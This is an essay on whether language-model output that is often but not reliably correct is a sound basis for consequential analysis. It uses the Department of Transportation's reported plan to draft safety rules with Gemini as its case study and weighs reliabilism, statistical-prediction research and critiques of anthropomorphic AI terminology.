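# Is approximate AI performance good enough for consequential analytic work?

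## What is being replaced, and by what

Analytic work produces a conclusion drawn from evidence, such as a company valuation, a legal memo, a diagnosis or an assessment of what a policy would do. Companies and governments now give some of this work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly language models, which are programs that generate text in response to a written request. The results are often good, but nothing in how these systems work guarantees that any single result is correct. People who receive a valuation or a diagnosis generally mean to act on it, and the dispute is over whether results that are often or mostly right are a good enough basis for doing so.

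### A plan to draft safety rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation writes the federal rules on aircraft safety, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. In January 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to draft such rules with Gemini, Google's language model. According to meeting notes that the reporters saw, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ" and then "We want good enough." He said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. Complex rules ordinarily take months, and sometimes years, to write and revise.

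The department had shown the idea to its staff the month before, at a demonstration that more than 100 employees attended. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed its keywords into Gemini and got back something that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency explains a rule it intends to make. One staff member recalled that the draft seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. According to one staff member, the presenter also called most of a preamble, the part that explains and justifies a rule, "word salad". This account rests on staff members' recollections, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

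The figure of 80% to 90% is a share of the labour, not a rate of accuracy. Labour is an awkward measure here because final rules often run to hundreds of pages, as the lawyer Jordan Ascher points out in a critique of the plan (Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*), and most of those pages are justification. A draft could therefore be nine-tenths complete by length and contain no rule. Nothing in the attendees' accounts suggests that the presenter gave Gemini accident records, engineering studies or cost data along with the keywords, so the draft had the form of an analysis without evidence specific to its subject. This was only a live demonstration, though, and a rule writer could supply all of that material in practice.

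Several staff members were unpersuaded and told ProPublica that rulemaking takes expertise in the subject and in existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, an injury or a death. Three people said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce, because staff would be there to catch them. One employee understood this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the department, compared the plan to having a high school intern do the rulemaking. Horton had left before the plan took shape, so he was judging the idea as an informed outsider.

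Before the demonstration, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* called AI a critical enabling capability, but its *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) conceded that the department still had a gap in the core technical capabilities it would need to carry out its plans at scale.

Public sources show only part of what has happened since. In January, ProPublica reported one staff member's statement that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. By August, the department was using agentic AI (a model that can take a series of actions with software tools) to sort public comments on proposed rules and detect their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The department's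 official list of its AI uses, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), is little help on drafting because it covers October and early November 2025, before the demonstration.

The most substantial development is a department-wide AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), dated 26 August 2026, though its effective date is still a placeholder. It requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results that go into a final action document, which is stricter than the position attendees remembered from December. However, the policy doesn't mention rulemaking or Gemini. A final rule would presumably count as a final action document, but it is less clear that a proposed rule would. The policy also requires the department to purge AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have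 moved them to an official recordkeeping system, so there may be no record of what a rule writer asked the AI or what it produced.

### Method and approximation

Zerzan's phrase conflates how high a standard a rule has to meet with how sure the agency can be that the rule meets it, whatever that standard is. A plain, unambitious rule can still do its job, and an agency might reasonably prefer one now to an excellent rule in three years. But even a modest standard for train brakes excludes a rule with the wrong stopping distance.

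Approximate performance means results that are right often or mostly, without a procedure that guarantees any single result. A rigorous method is a procedure whose steps people can state and check and which, if they follow it, supports its conclusion to a known standard. Suppose an engineer wants to know what share of the country's tank cars have a faulty valve. The engineer draws a random sample, counts the faults and computes a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give one containing the true share. The method can still produce an interval that misses the true share, but its error rate follows from the steps themselves, and a sceptic can check whether the sample was random and the arithmetic correct.

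Testing an AI system on a thousand cases gives a useful measure of its error rate on similar cases, but the user must judge whether today's case is similar. The engineer also relies on an assumption, that the sample is random, but can make it true by drawing the sample properly.

Some of what federal rule writers do is close to rigorous, since a cost estimate has a stated formula and a colleague can look up a citation. Much of the rest is the judgement of people who have worked on brakes or pipelines for decades, which nobody could write down as a procedure. Both are subject to public notice and comment and possible court review, and the law requires the agency to give reasons for what it does. Gemini would therefore replace part of a process that already includes approximate performance.

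Analytic work is consequential when someone will act on it, so that an undetected error (one that survives all checking and gets acted on) loses money or harms people's rights, health or safety. U.S. Department of Transportation policy has a similar category, "high-impact AI", for output that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on such things as health, safety and critical infrastructure. Whether AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision is open to argument once an employee has read and signed the draft. The definition used here avoids that question because it doesn't depend on who drafted the work, so a pipeline rule is consequential whether a person or an AI wrote it.

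### How the systems produce an answer

A language model first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. A very large network of arithmetic operations then combines those numbers and gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, z, as a candidate to come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

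Here p_i is the probability of token i, and T, the "temperature", controls how random the choice of token is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the extended text. A thousand-word memo takes more than a thousand rounds.

The scores depend on the network's internal settings, which are determined by training. Developers first adjust them, using an enormous body of human writing, so that the model gives high probability to the token that actually came next. They then train the model further on examples and ratings of good replies. Both stages considerably favour true statements, because these are common in careful writing and raters tend to prefer them, so the answers are often right. But neither stage adds a step that requires the system to check a sentence against the facts before producing it. If a draft preamble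 calls for a study of braking distances, a likely author, year and journal can all score well even if no such study exists. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a text's verisimilitude as "only loosely correlated with its accuracy". Setting the temperature to zero does not help, because it only removes the randomness from the choice of token, and the most probable token may still be wrong.

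A system that can't guarantee a correct answer can still have a very high success rate, and critics sometimes overstate the limitation. Elizabeth Skerry of the advocacy group Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, likens the technology to predictive text on a smartphone (Skerry, in *Don’t Believe the Hype*). The comparison is a fair description of the output step, but it doesn't show how good the predictions are. To put high probability on the correct last line of a long calculation, a network has to compute something that keeps track of the calculation, which a phone keyboard does not do.

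A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Typically, developers have it attempt problems with known answers many times, then adjust its parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more probable. When the model is later given a question, it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. This tends to improve the answer because the model can build on intermediate results and correct earlier mistakes. Training makes bad steps less likely, but the model still generates every step by sampling tokens, and no rule excludes invalid steps as it would in a formal proof.

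Journalists and developers often describe this in terms of human thought. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s newest reasoning model o3-pro surpasses rivals on multiple benchmarks* (2025), for instance, describes reasoning models as "carefully considering their responses". Sceptics of the DOT plan deny that language models are capable of human reasoning at all. Some writers avoid taking a side by using the label "simulated reasoning" for the step-by-step text that a model generates before answering, which leaves open whether producing that text is reasoning. That neutrality is useful, but the label does not show whether a model's answers are reliable. A person deciding whether to trust a result has a more pressing need to know whether the written steps played any part in producing the answer, because if they didn't, checking the steps does not check the answer.

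An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as file access, code execution and web search. The model receives a task and a description of the tools, then writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it writes a final answer. When an agent adds up a column of costs by running code, the sum is as dependable as any computer's, but the model still chooses the column and decides that a sum is the right thing to compute. Longer tasks also create more chances for error. If an agent needs 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all 50 without an error only about 60% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because real agents can detect and fix their mistakes, or lower, if one early error throws off every later step.

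Inspecting the AI system itself would do little to solve these problems at present. In the Bloomberg report excerpted by SEJ, Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida said it is generally not possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

### From a test score to a decision

Since the procedure gives no guarantee, the argument for relying on these systems has to come from their record. It usually takes the form of a short inference: the system scores well on tests, so we may act on its output. As it stands this does not follow. It needs at least four further assumptions:

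1. The test resembles the job.
2. At the measured rate, errors are rare enough.
3. The errors that do occur are mild, or somebody catches them.
4. The alternative is no better.

The middle two assumptions work together. Let e be the share of outputs on the actual job that contain an error, c the share of those errors that checking catches, and L the average cost of an error that gets through. The expected loss per piece of work is e(1 − c)L. If 5% of memos contain an error and checking catches half of those errors, a thousand memos will contain about 25 errors that someone acts on. Whether 25 is tolerable depends on L. A test score helps estimate only e, and only to the extent that the first assumption holds.

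The DOT plan puts pressure on all four. ProPublica's account of the December demonstration includes a single live example and no test of draft rules, so the inference there rested on weaker evidence than a test score. Agencies could run tests that resemble the job. Ascher's *First Principles* suggests having a model summarise the public comments from past rulemakings and comparing the summaries with what agency staff concluded at the time. That would be a decent measure for comment review, but drafting is harder to test this way because two quite different rules can both be sound.

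The plan's two aims conflict when it comes to catching errors. Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone", and the more drafts there are, the less attention a fixed number of reviewers can give each one. Meanwhile, the department was losing staff. Federal data cited by ProPublica showed a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office. Ascher's *First Principles* argues that an agency should use these systems only as far as its staff can review the output, and not at all where checking an answer takes as much effort as producing it. A lawyer can confirm that a rule fits the holding of one case, but confirming a model's conclusion that the rule fits all relevant precedent means redoing most of the research. Skerry goes further and expects that verifying an AI-built rulemaking record would usually take longer than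 having experts build it. That is a guess, and the answer probably varies with the task, but to settle it someone would have to measure how the two times compare. Reviewers may also stop checking carefully, as they have in other organisations.

The plan's supporters have most to say about the fourth assumption. Human drafting is slow, and a safety rule that arrives two years late leaves people unprotected for those two years. Human drafters also make mistakes. Ascher, a critic of the plan, grants that none of the risks is entirely new, since senior officials have always had to delegate to fallible subordinates. But the comparison is seldom simply between Gemini and an expert. An agency could also have the expert use Gemini as a research assistant, which several of the academics and researchers ProPublica consulted thought might be useful under close supervision.

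People who disagree about cases like this one mostly hold one of three positions. Some think a strong record is enough to justify relying on a system even if no one can explain how it works, much as it is for a drug whose mechanism is unknown. Others think analysis needs a sound method, because people should act on a conclusion only if someone can show how the evidence supports it, and a success rate can't show that for a particular case. A third group thinks the answer depends on the work, and would judge each use by how much harm an undetected error would do and how errors could be caught.

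## The case that good results are enough

Someone can think a strong record is enough without holding any view about what happens inside a language model. Sébastien Bubeck, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, comes close to this position in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* "We're trying to be useful," Bubeck said, and "It's more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to discount an achievement because of how a model reached it. Bubeck could point to a result from May 2026, when one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in a single attempt. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who is more sceptical of such models, offered AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a precedent.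 Nobody knows which statistical associations AlphaFold uses, but they seem to work.

Mathematics and protein structure are favourable cases, however, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line and a laboratory can measure a protein. Bubeck was talking about speeding up scientific research, not about legal memos or pipeline rules. Where nobody can check an output so directly, trust in it has to rest on the system's past results, and justifying that trust takes more argument than Bubeck gave. He also does not treat the process as irrelevant, since in the same interview he described the model as "reasoning like a human would".

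### Reasoning as a behaviour

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend a more modest version of that claim, which doesn't require the model to understand anything. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. This definition doesn't mention understanding, so on their view reasoning can be purely a matter of behaviour. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud by writing out a possible route to the answer, testing it, and trying another if the test fails. They cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems if they write intermediate steps than if they must answer at once. Kempt and Lavie conclude that the imitation is reasoning because it does what reasoning is supposed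 to do.

Felin and Holweg, whom Kempt and Lavie discuss at length, argue that people reason from causal theories of the world, which let them rule some things out as impossible, while a language model has only patterns in data. Kempt and Lavie accept this difference but reply that most people usually don't reason from first principles either. Children learn to reason by copying others, and adults use many effective shortcuts without knowing why they work. If that counts as reasoning in people, it would be odd not to call it reasoning when a machine does something similar.

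They concede that the process is "brittle and not very reliable", since unusual inputs easily cause errors and one wrong step can carry through to the final answer. The models also lack common sense and grounding in the physical world. On subjects such as human psychology, or practical skills that people rarely write down, a conclusion may look logical and still be "incredibly off the mark".

With those concessions, the argument answers one quick objection to using language models for analysis, that they can't reason and so can't analyse anything. It doesn't give a reason to rely on them, because people often reason badly too, and no employer would accept a valuation merely because its author had reasoned about it. The argument also works best if a model's written steps help to produce its answer, and some experiments on chains of thought give reason to doubt that they do.

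### Justification without inspection

Reliabilism, a philosophical theory that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, fits the results-first position. According to the theory, a person is justified in holding a belief if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. Sight and memory qualify, but wishful thinking and guesswork don't. The person need not know how the process works, just as people who know nothing about the retina are justified in believing that there is a tree outside the window. The process can produce some false beliefs, but the share of true ones must be well above half, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). Goldman left the exact threshold vague.

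Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted the theory to computer simulations. A large simulation performs far more steps than anyone could follow and check, a property that philosophers call epistemic opacity. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek instead hold that researchers are justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process, and that they can establish this from outside. They call the view computational reliabilism and describe four sources of evidence for reliability:

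1. Verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its output with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis. Researchers build several models with different structures and look for results on which they agree.
3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations of the same techniques.
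4. Expert knowledge, which people use to choose the assumptions and to judge whether a result is in a plausible range.

One example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. The first modeled individual people and their contacts, and the second modeled whole populations linked by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, although the population model's estimate of the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher. The similar timing is a reason to believe that prediction, because two such different models are unlikely to produce it by accident.

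Of the four sources, Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as strong, because both rest on mathematics, and expert knowledge as rather weak by itself, though they allow that it matters more in fields where data are scarce, such as climate science. Unlike Goldman, they also require a researcher who relies on a test of reliability to be able to give reasons for trusting that test.

Language models meet these standards unevenly. Verification is of little use because there is no mathematical model of a good legal memo to check the program against. Several models can answer the same question, but their agreement is weaker evidence if developers trained them on much the same text, because they may then make the same mistakes. Language models also have a short history, and part of it stops applying with each new version. The case for relying on them therefore rests mostly on validation,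 in the form of test scores.

The extra requirement for reasons helps with a well-known objection to Goldman. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Most people feel that he isn't justified in believing this, even though the process that produced the belief is reliable. A manager who acts on an AI system's valuation without having seen any evidence of its accuracy is in much the same position, even if the system is excellent. Computational reliabilism can accommodate this judgment, but only because it requires that the results be good and that someone has examined them.

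Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and relies even less on results alone. In this version, reliability depends on technical performance, sound scientific practice and acceptance by a community able to judge the work. The paper's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means it would correctly rank a pair of photos, one from each group, about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently picked up some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán nevertheless denies that the network's output could justify believing someone is a criminal,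 however accurate the network is.

This verdict is awkward for anyone who cites reliabilism to argue that good results are enough, because the network scored high and the theory's own advocate still rejects its output. A defender could reply that the network had a good record only at sorting those photos, and that judging whether a stranger is a criminal is a different task. That is plausible, but a defender who says it concedes that a score is meaningless until someone specifies which task it measures.

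A weaker version of the theory is easier to defend. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability gives a person "defeasible reasons", which other evidence can override, to use a system's output in acting and in further thinking. On this version, a doctor may start from a system's reading of an X-ray but must drop it if the patient's symptoms suggest a different diagnosis.

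### Simple formulas against experts

The best empirical precedent for trusting results over understanding is a study published by the Illinois parole board in 1928. The sociologist Burgess predicted how 3,000 parolees would fare by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each one's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also judged parolees. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

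By 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl could review about 20 comparisons of this kind. In every one, a statistical method did at least as well as expert judgement, according to the later account in Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

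*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the formulas didn't even have to be good. A linear model multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past data, a technique called regression. Dawes compared regression with two simpler methods. One put the variables on a common scale and weighted them equally, and the other chose weights at random but kept the direction of each variable right. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The regression figures come from cases that weren't used to set the weights.

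| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

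The judges in the last row were the admissions committee that had let the students in. Their figure is based on only 23 students because the committee's rating scale kept changing. That row is weak evidence on its own, but the pattern across the rows is harder to dismiss.

Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies that compared experts with mechanical prediction on subjects such as medical diagnosis, parole violation and business bankruptcy. Mechanical prediction was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. "Clearly better" meant a gap roughly the size of that between 50% and 60% correct. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate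 on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

These findings undermine the assumption that an expert who weighs all the evidence and can explain the conclusion must be a better guide than a procedure that involves no understanding. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making high-stakes judgements should sometimes defer to a formula that a smart 8-year-old could work out. But a formula can beat the experts and still be inaccurate. A correlation of .48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the students' ratings. One dean, told that a formula correlated about .4 with later ratings and the committee about .2, answered "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that a little predictive power is better than less, and that much of what happens to a 20-year-old may be unpredictable by any method. His reply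 is a fair defence of using the formula to choose among applicants, because somebody has to be chosen, but it would be a poor defence of a structural survey.

Language models differ from these formulas in several ways that weaken the analogy. The formulas were fixed, whereas a language model that samples its words may answer the same question differently on another day. Grove and Meehl counted a procedure as mechanical only if its predictions were "precisely reproducible", so by their definition a chatbot that reads a prisoner's file and gives an opinion is closer to the psychiatrists than to Burgess's count. Consistency may also be part of why the formulas did better than human judges. When researchers fitted a linear model to a judge's own past judgements, the model usually predicted outcomes better than the judge did. One explanation is that it kept the judge's general policy but removed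 the day-to-day variation.

The formulas also only combined evidence that people had chosen. In Dawes's account, people are good at deciding what to look for and bad at combining it. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features they had recorded did. A language model that writes a policy assessment chooses the evidence as well as combining it, and the studies of formulas don't support handing over that choice.

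Burgess's method was also more transparent than a language model, because anyone could read its 21 factors and see what they left out. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and a researcher who then learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. The researcher can safely override the formula because it clearly doesn't account for injuries. A language model, unlike the formula, can use a note about the cast, and probably will. But if it still gives 84%, the user can't easily tell whether it failed to use the note or gave it little weight for some reason.

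Finally, researchers could check the formulas' predictions against what happened, such as whether a parolee violated parole or what grades a student got. Many analyses have no such outcome to check against. A company that declines to make an acquisition, for example, never learns whether its valuation was sound. The precedent therefore applies best to narrow, repeated tasks with recorded outcomes, done by a model whose version and instructions stay the same. It is weakest for the open-ended work that language models have recently made possible.

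### Analysis that would not otherwise happen

The results-first position also has an argument from cost, which doesn't require AI to match experts. Meehl estimated that deciding about a patient in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. A language model can widen that gap and extend the savings to tasks that have no formula. Some organizations would otherwise have no analysis. A small charity that can't afford a lawyer may sign its lease unread, and a town council may adopt a parking scheme without looking at its own data.

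The earlier formula for expected loss can be extended to show when this works. Its e, c and L stand for the error rate, the share of errors caught and the average cost of one that gets through. Let B be the benefit of a correct analysis and k the cost of producing and checking one. If a caught error brings no benefit and does no harm, approximate analysis beats doing nothing when

(1 − e)B − e(1 − c)L > k

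Suppose that each lease review costs the charity $5, a correct review is worth $200, one review in ten contains an error, and nobody checks the reviews. If an error costs $1,000, the charity gains an average of $75 per review compared with signing the lease unread. If an error costs $2,000, it loses an average of $25.

A free or nearly free analysis can be worse than none, because people behave differently when they have one. Someone who knows that nobody has read the lease may keep money in reserve, but may not do so after getting a confident memo about it. L has to include the harm from that lost caution. The economic argument also applies only where the alternative is no analysis. The Department of Transportation already had people who drafted rules, so its plan would mostly replace careful analysis with faster analysis. To use the argument there, its supporters would have to show that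 the time saved lets the department issue useful rules it would otherwise never have written.

### How similar is the next case?

Reliabilism, the studies of formulas and the economic argument all depend on generalizing from past cases to a new one. A track record supports using a system only on cases like those in the record, but every case is like others in many ways. Statisticians call the group they assign a case to its reference class. Grove and Meehl illustrate the problem with the chance that Meehl, then 75, would die within the year. An actuary could start with the figure for white men of that age. His damaged heart valve raises the figure, his daily five-mile walk lowers it, and his enlarged left ventricle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its own class. Just ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 classes, most of which would contain too few people to give a stable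 figure.

A system that is right on 95% of legal questions might be right on 85% of questions about employment law and on 60% of those where the statute changed last month. A user asking about a newly changed employment statute should care about the 60%, but probably only knows the 95%. Reliabilists face the same difficulty, which they call the generality problem. If Smith looks out on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree outside, the process behind his belief could be described as vision, vision in good light, or the recognition of maples, and each has its own rate of success. Reliability also depends on the period measured. Weather forecasting is more reliable than it was twenty years ago, and an AI developer can change a model overnight.

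Mitchell has a reservation about putting results first. "You want the right answer for the right reason," she told Quanta Magazine, "so you can trust these things". Knowing why a method works helps a person see where it will stop working, which a success rate alone does not show. An engineer who knows that a braking formula assumes dry rails will not use it in snow.

Defenders of statistical prediction had heard this objection for decades and had good replies. One is that clinical judgment has the same weakness, because a clinician's experience is also a record of past cases, usually from other places and without a tally of the misses. If clinicians could generally tell which exceptional patients the formula would fail for, as they often believe, they would have beaten it overall by overriding it, and they didn't. Grove and Meehl also point out that refusing to use statistics for an individual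 is hardly rational, since a person forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose the revolver with one bullet over the one with five.

They also argue that a modest change of population would not eliminate a large advantage. If a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it would still be ahead after losing 10% at a new clinic. Losses should be small for linear models because, mathematically, quite different sets of weights produce similar predictions as long as each weight has the right sign. Nobody has a comparable result for language models, and the brittleness that Kempt and Lavie concede suggests that a small change in a case can sometimes make a large difference. But a system can also work on a wider range of cases than its critics expect. Durán notes that AlphaFold can predict some protein structures with atomic accuracy even where no similar structure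 is known. Biologists could establish this only by comparing its predictions with measured structures.

Building a record on one's own cases is the most practical reply, and the one that carries over best to AI. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic can have a trainee or a supervised clerk tally a formula's hits and misses over a few hundred patients. An insurer could do the same with an AI system that sorts claims. If it checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds 15 errors, the error rate for claims of that kind is probably between about 3% and 8%, and the insurer can decide whether that is acceptable. It would need to repeat the check when the developer changes the model or when the claims change. A department that writes one rule on tank car brakes every ten years may learn that the rule was wrong only when a train fails to stop, and it cannot build such a record because it will never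 see 300 similar cases.

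## The case that analysis needs a sound method

Where nobody can collect a few hundred similar cases, a person deciding whether to trust an analysis has to look at how its author reached the conclusion. Many people want a sound method even where the track record is good, for at least four reasons that they often conflate when arguing. Some of these reasons depend on AI systems making mistakes and weaken as the systems improve, while others would apply even to a system that was nearly always right.

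### The right answer for the wrong reason

Mitchell wants the right answer "for the right reason" because of a problem that Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls shortcut learning. A system picks up statistical associations in its training data that give correct answers there but have little to do with the subject. Suppose a bank trains a system on old loan files, and one cautious branch attached long appendices to its doubtful loans. The system may learn that long files mean default. If so, it will do well on test files from the same bank but badly at a bank with different filing habits, and the second bank won't be able to tell this from the test score.

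Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, makes a similar demand. Linzen told Quanta Magazine that people want a system "to be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not they call that reasoning. An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right result for every input of a stated kind. Long multiplication works on numbers of three digits or thirty, but someone who has memorised thousands of products and guesses the rest well might do equally well on a test of small numbers. Linzen's demand has the advantage that outsiders can test whether a system meets it by making the inputs longer or more unusual, without first settling how the system works.

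Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that reasoning models mostly don't learn the algorithm. His working hypothesis is that they perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, they combine plausible steps from the many worked examples in their training, and become unreliable when a problem needs more steps than those examples prepared them for. Bubeck replies that an Apple experiment showing such a collapse reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Both could be partly right, since Kambhampati accepts that newer models get further before they fail.

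The usual reply to this argument is AlphaFold, which biologists trust without an explanation. Mitchell, who raised the example, said that the importance of understanding the process depends on the case. Biologists can check AlphaFold's predictions against laboratory measurements, so they don't need an explanation to trust them. A policy assessment often can't be checked until years after the decision, if ever.

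A stated method doesn't guarantee success on new cases either. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. Anyone could read the rules and trace how they led to a conclusion. The programs still failed in unfamiliar situations because, as Mitchell explains, the specialists had relied on common sense they never thought to write down. Users therefore need to know the conditions under which a method works as well as its steps.

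This argument weakens as accuracy rises, if testers measure it on varied cases, including some chosen to be unlike the training data. A shortcut is a rule that fails on cases unlike the data it was learned from, so a system that still succeeds on them probably isn't using one, or is using one that works so broadly that its difference from a sound method hardly matters.

Rare but serious errors are hard to rule out by testing alone. If a system makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Three thousand perfect results are therefore compatible with an error rate of one in a thousand. A regulator who needed to show that the rate was below one in a million would have to check about three million cases without finding an error. An engineer can derive a train's stopping distance from the mechanics of braking without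 testing millions of trains, although the derivation is only as good as its assumptions about the rails and the brakes.

### Wishful mnemonics

Kambhampati mainly objects to what people say these systems can do. He told Quanta Magazine that many in the field are willing to claim an ability now because it might become real later, which he called investment, not science.

The complaint dates back at least to McDermott (1976), whose *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* attacked "wishful mnemonics". Mnemonics here are the names programmers give to parts of a program as reminders of what they are for. A researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the research was supposed to show, and may mislead other people and "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements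 some part of understanding.

Mitchell extends the point to the names of tests. Researchers called one widely used set of language tasks the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Machines soon outscored people on tests of this kind, and the press reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named for, and many allowed shortcuts. A law firm can make the same mistake when it buys a system with the top score on a test of "legal reasoning", because a well-chosen name can make the test's resemblance to the job seem too obvious to check.

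Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, apply the criticism to reasoning models. They object to treating the text a model writes before answering as a record of thought, though they don't dispute that models do better when they write it. Training rewards a correct final answer and doesn't guarantee that the text leading up to it is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that an early version of its R1 model mixed English and Chinese in this text, and it trained the released version partly to stop that. This training made the text easier to read, but readability is no evidence that the steps are sound. Kambhampati and colleagues worry that it gives users false confidence.

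One answer is that such words are harmless shorthand. The essayist in Quanta Magazine compares "reasoning" to the "horse" in horsepower, which nobody takes literally. Mitchell had already considered and rejected this defence, because the shorthand misleads the public and can influence how experts think about their own systems. The comparison is also imperfect, because horsepower is a unit with a fixed definition, and a driver who hears the word doesn't expect the car to resemble a horse in other ways. But a manager who hears that a system "reasons" may well expect it to notice a missing premise or to say when the evidence is too thin. Other professions use wishful names too. A "due diligence" report, for example, may have involved little diligence. McDermott ended his paper by granting that people in other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults".

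This is a good argument about how to describe AI systems but a weak one against using them. A buyer can follow McDermott's advice by removing every mental verb from the sales pitch and calling the product G0034. There isn't much of a case for using G0034 if only the names of tests remain. But if the pitch still includes a trial on 3,000 of the buyer's own insurance claims, in which G0034 classified 2,940 correctly, there is a strong case for using it on similar claims. High accuracy on the actual job meets Kambhampati's demand that people show an ability before they claim it.

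### When the reasons are the product

Someone who hires a surveyor mainly wants to know whether the roof will hold, and the report's reasoning matters because it makes the answer more believable. In other work, people need the reasons themselves. A court that rules against a defendant has to explain why, and so does an agency that orders a trucking company to replace its brakes.

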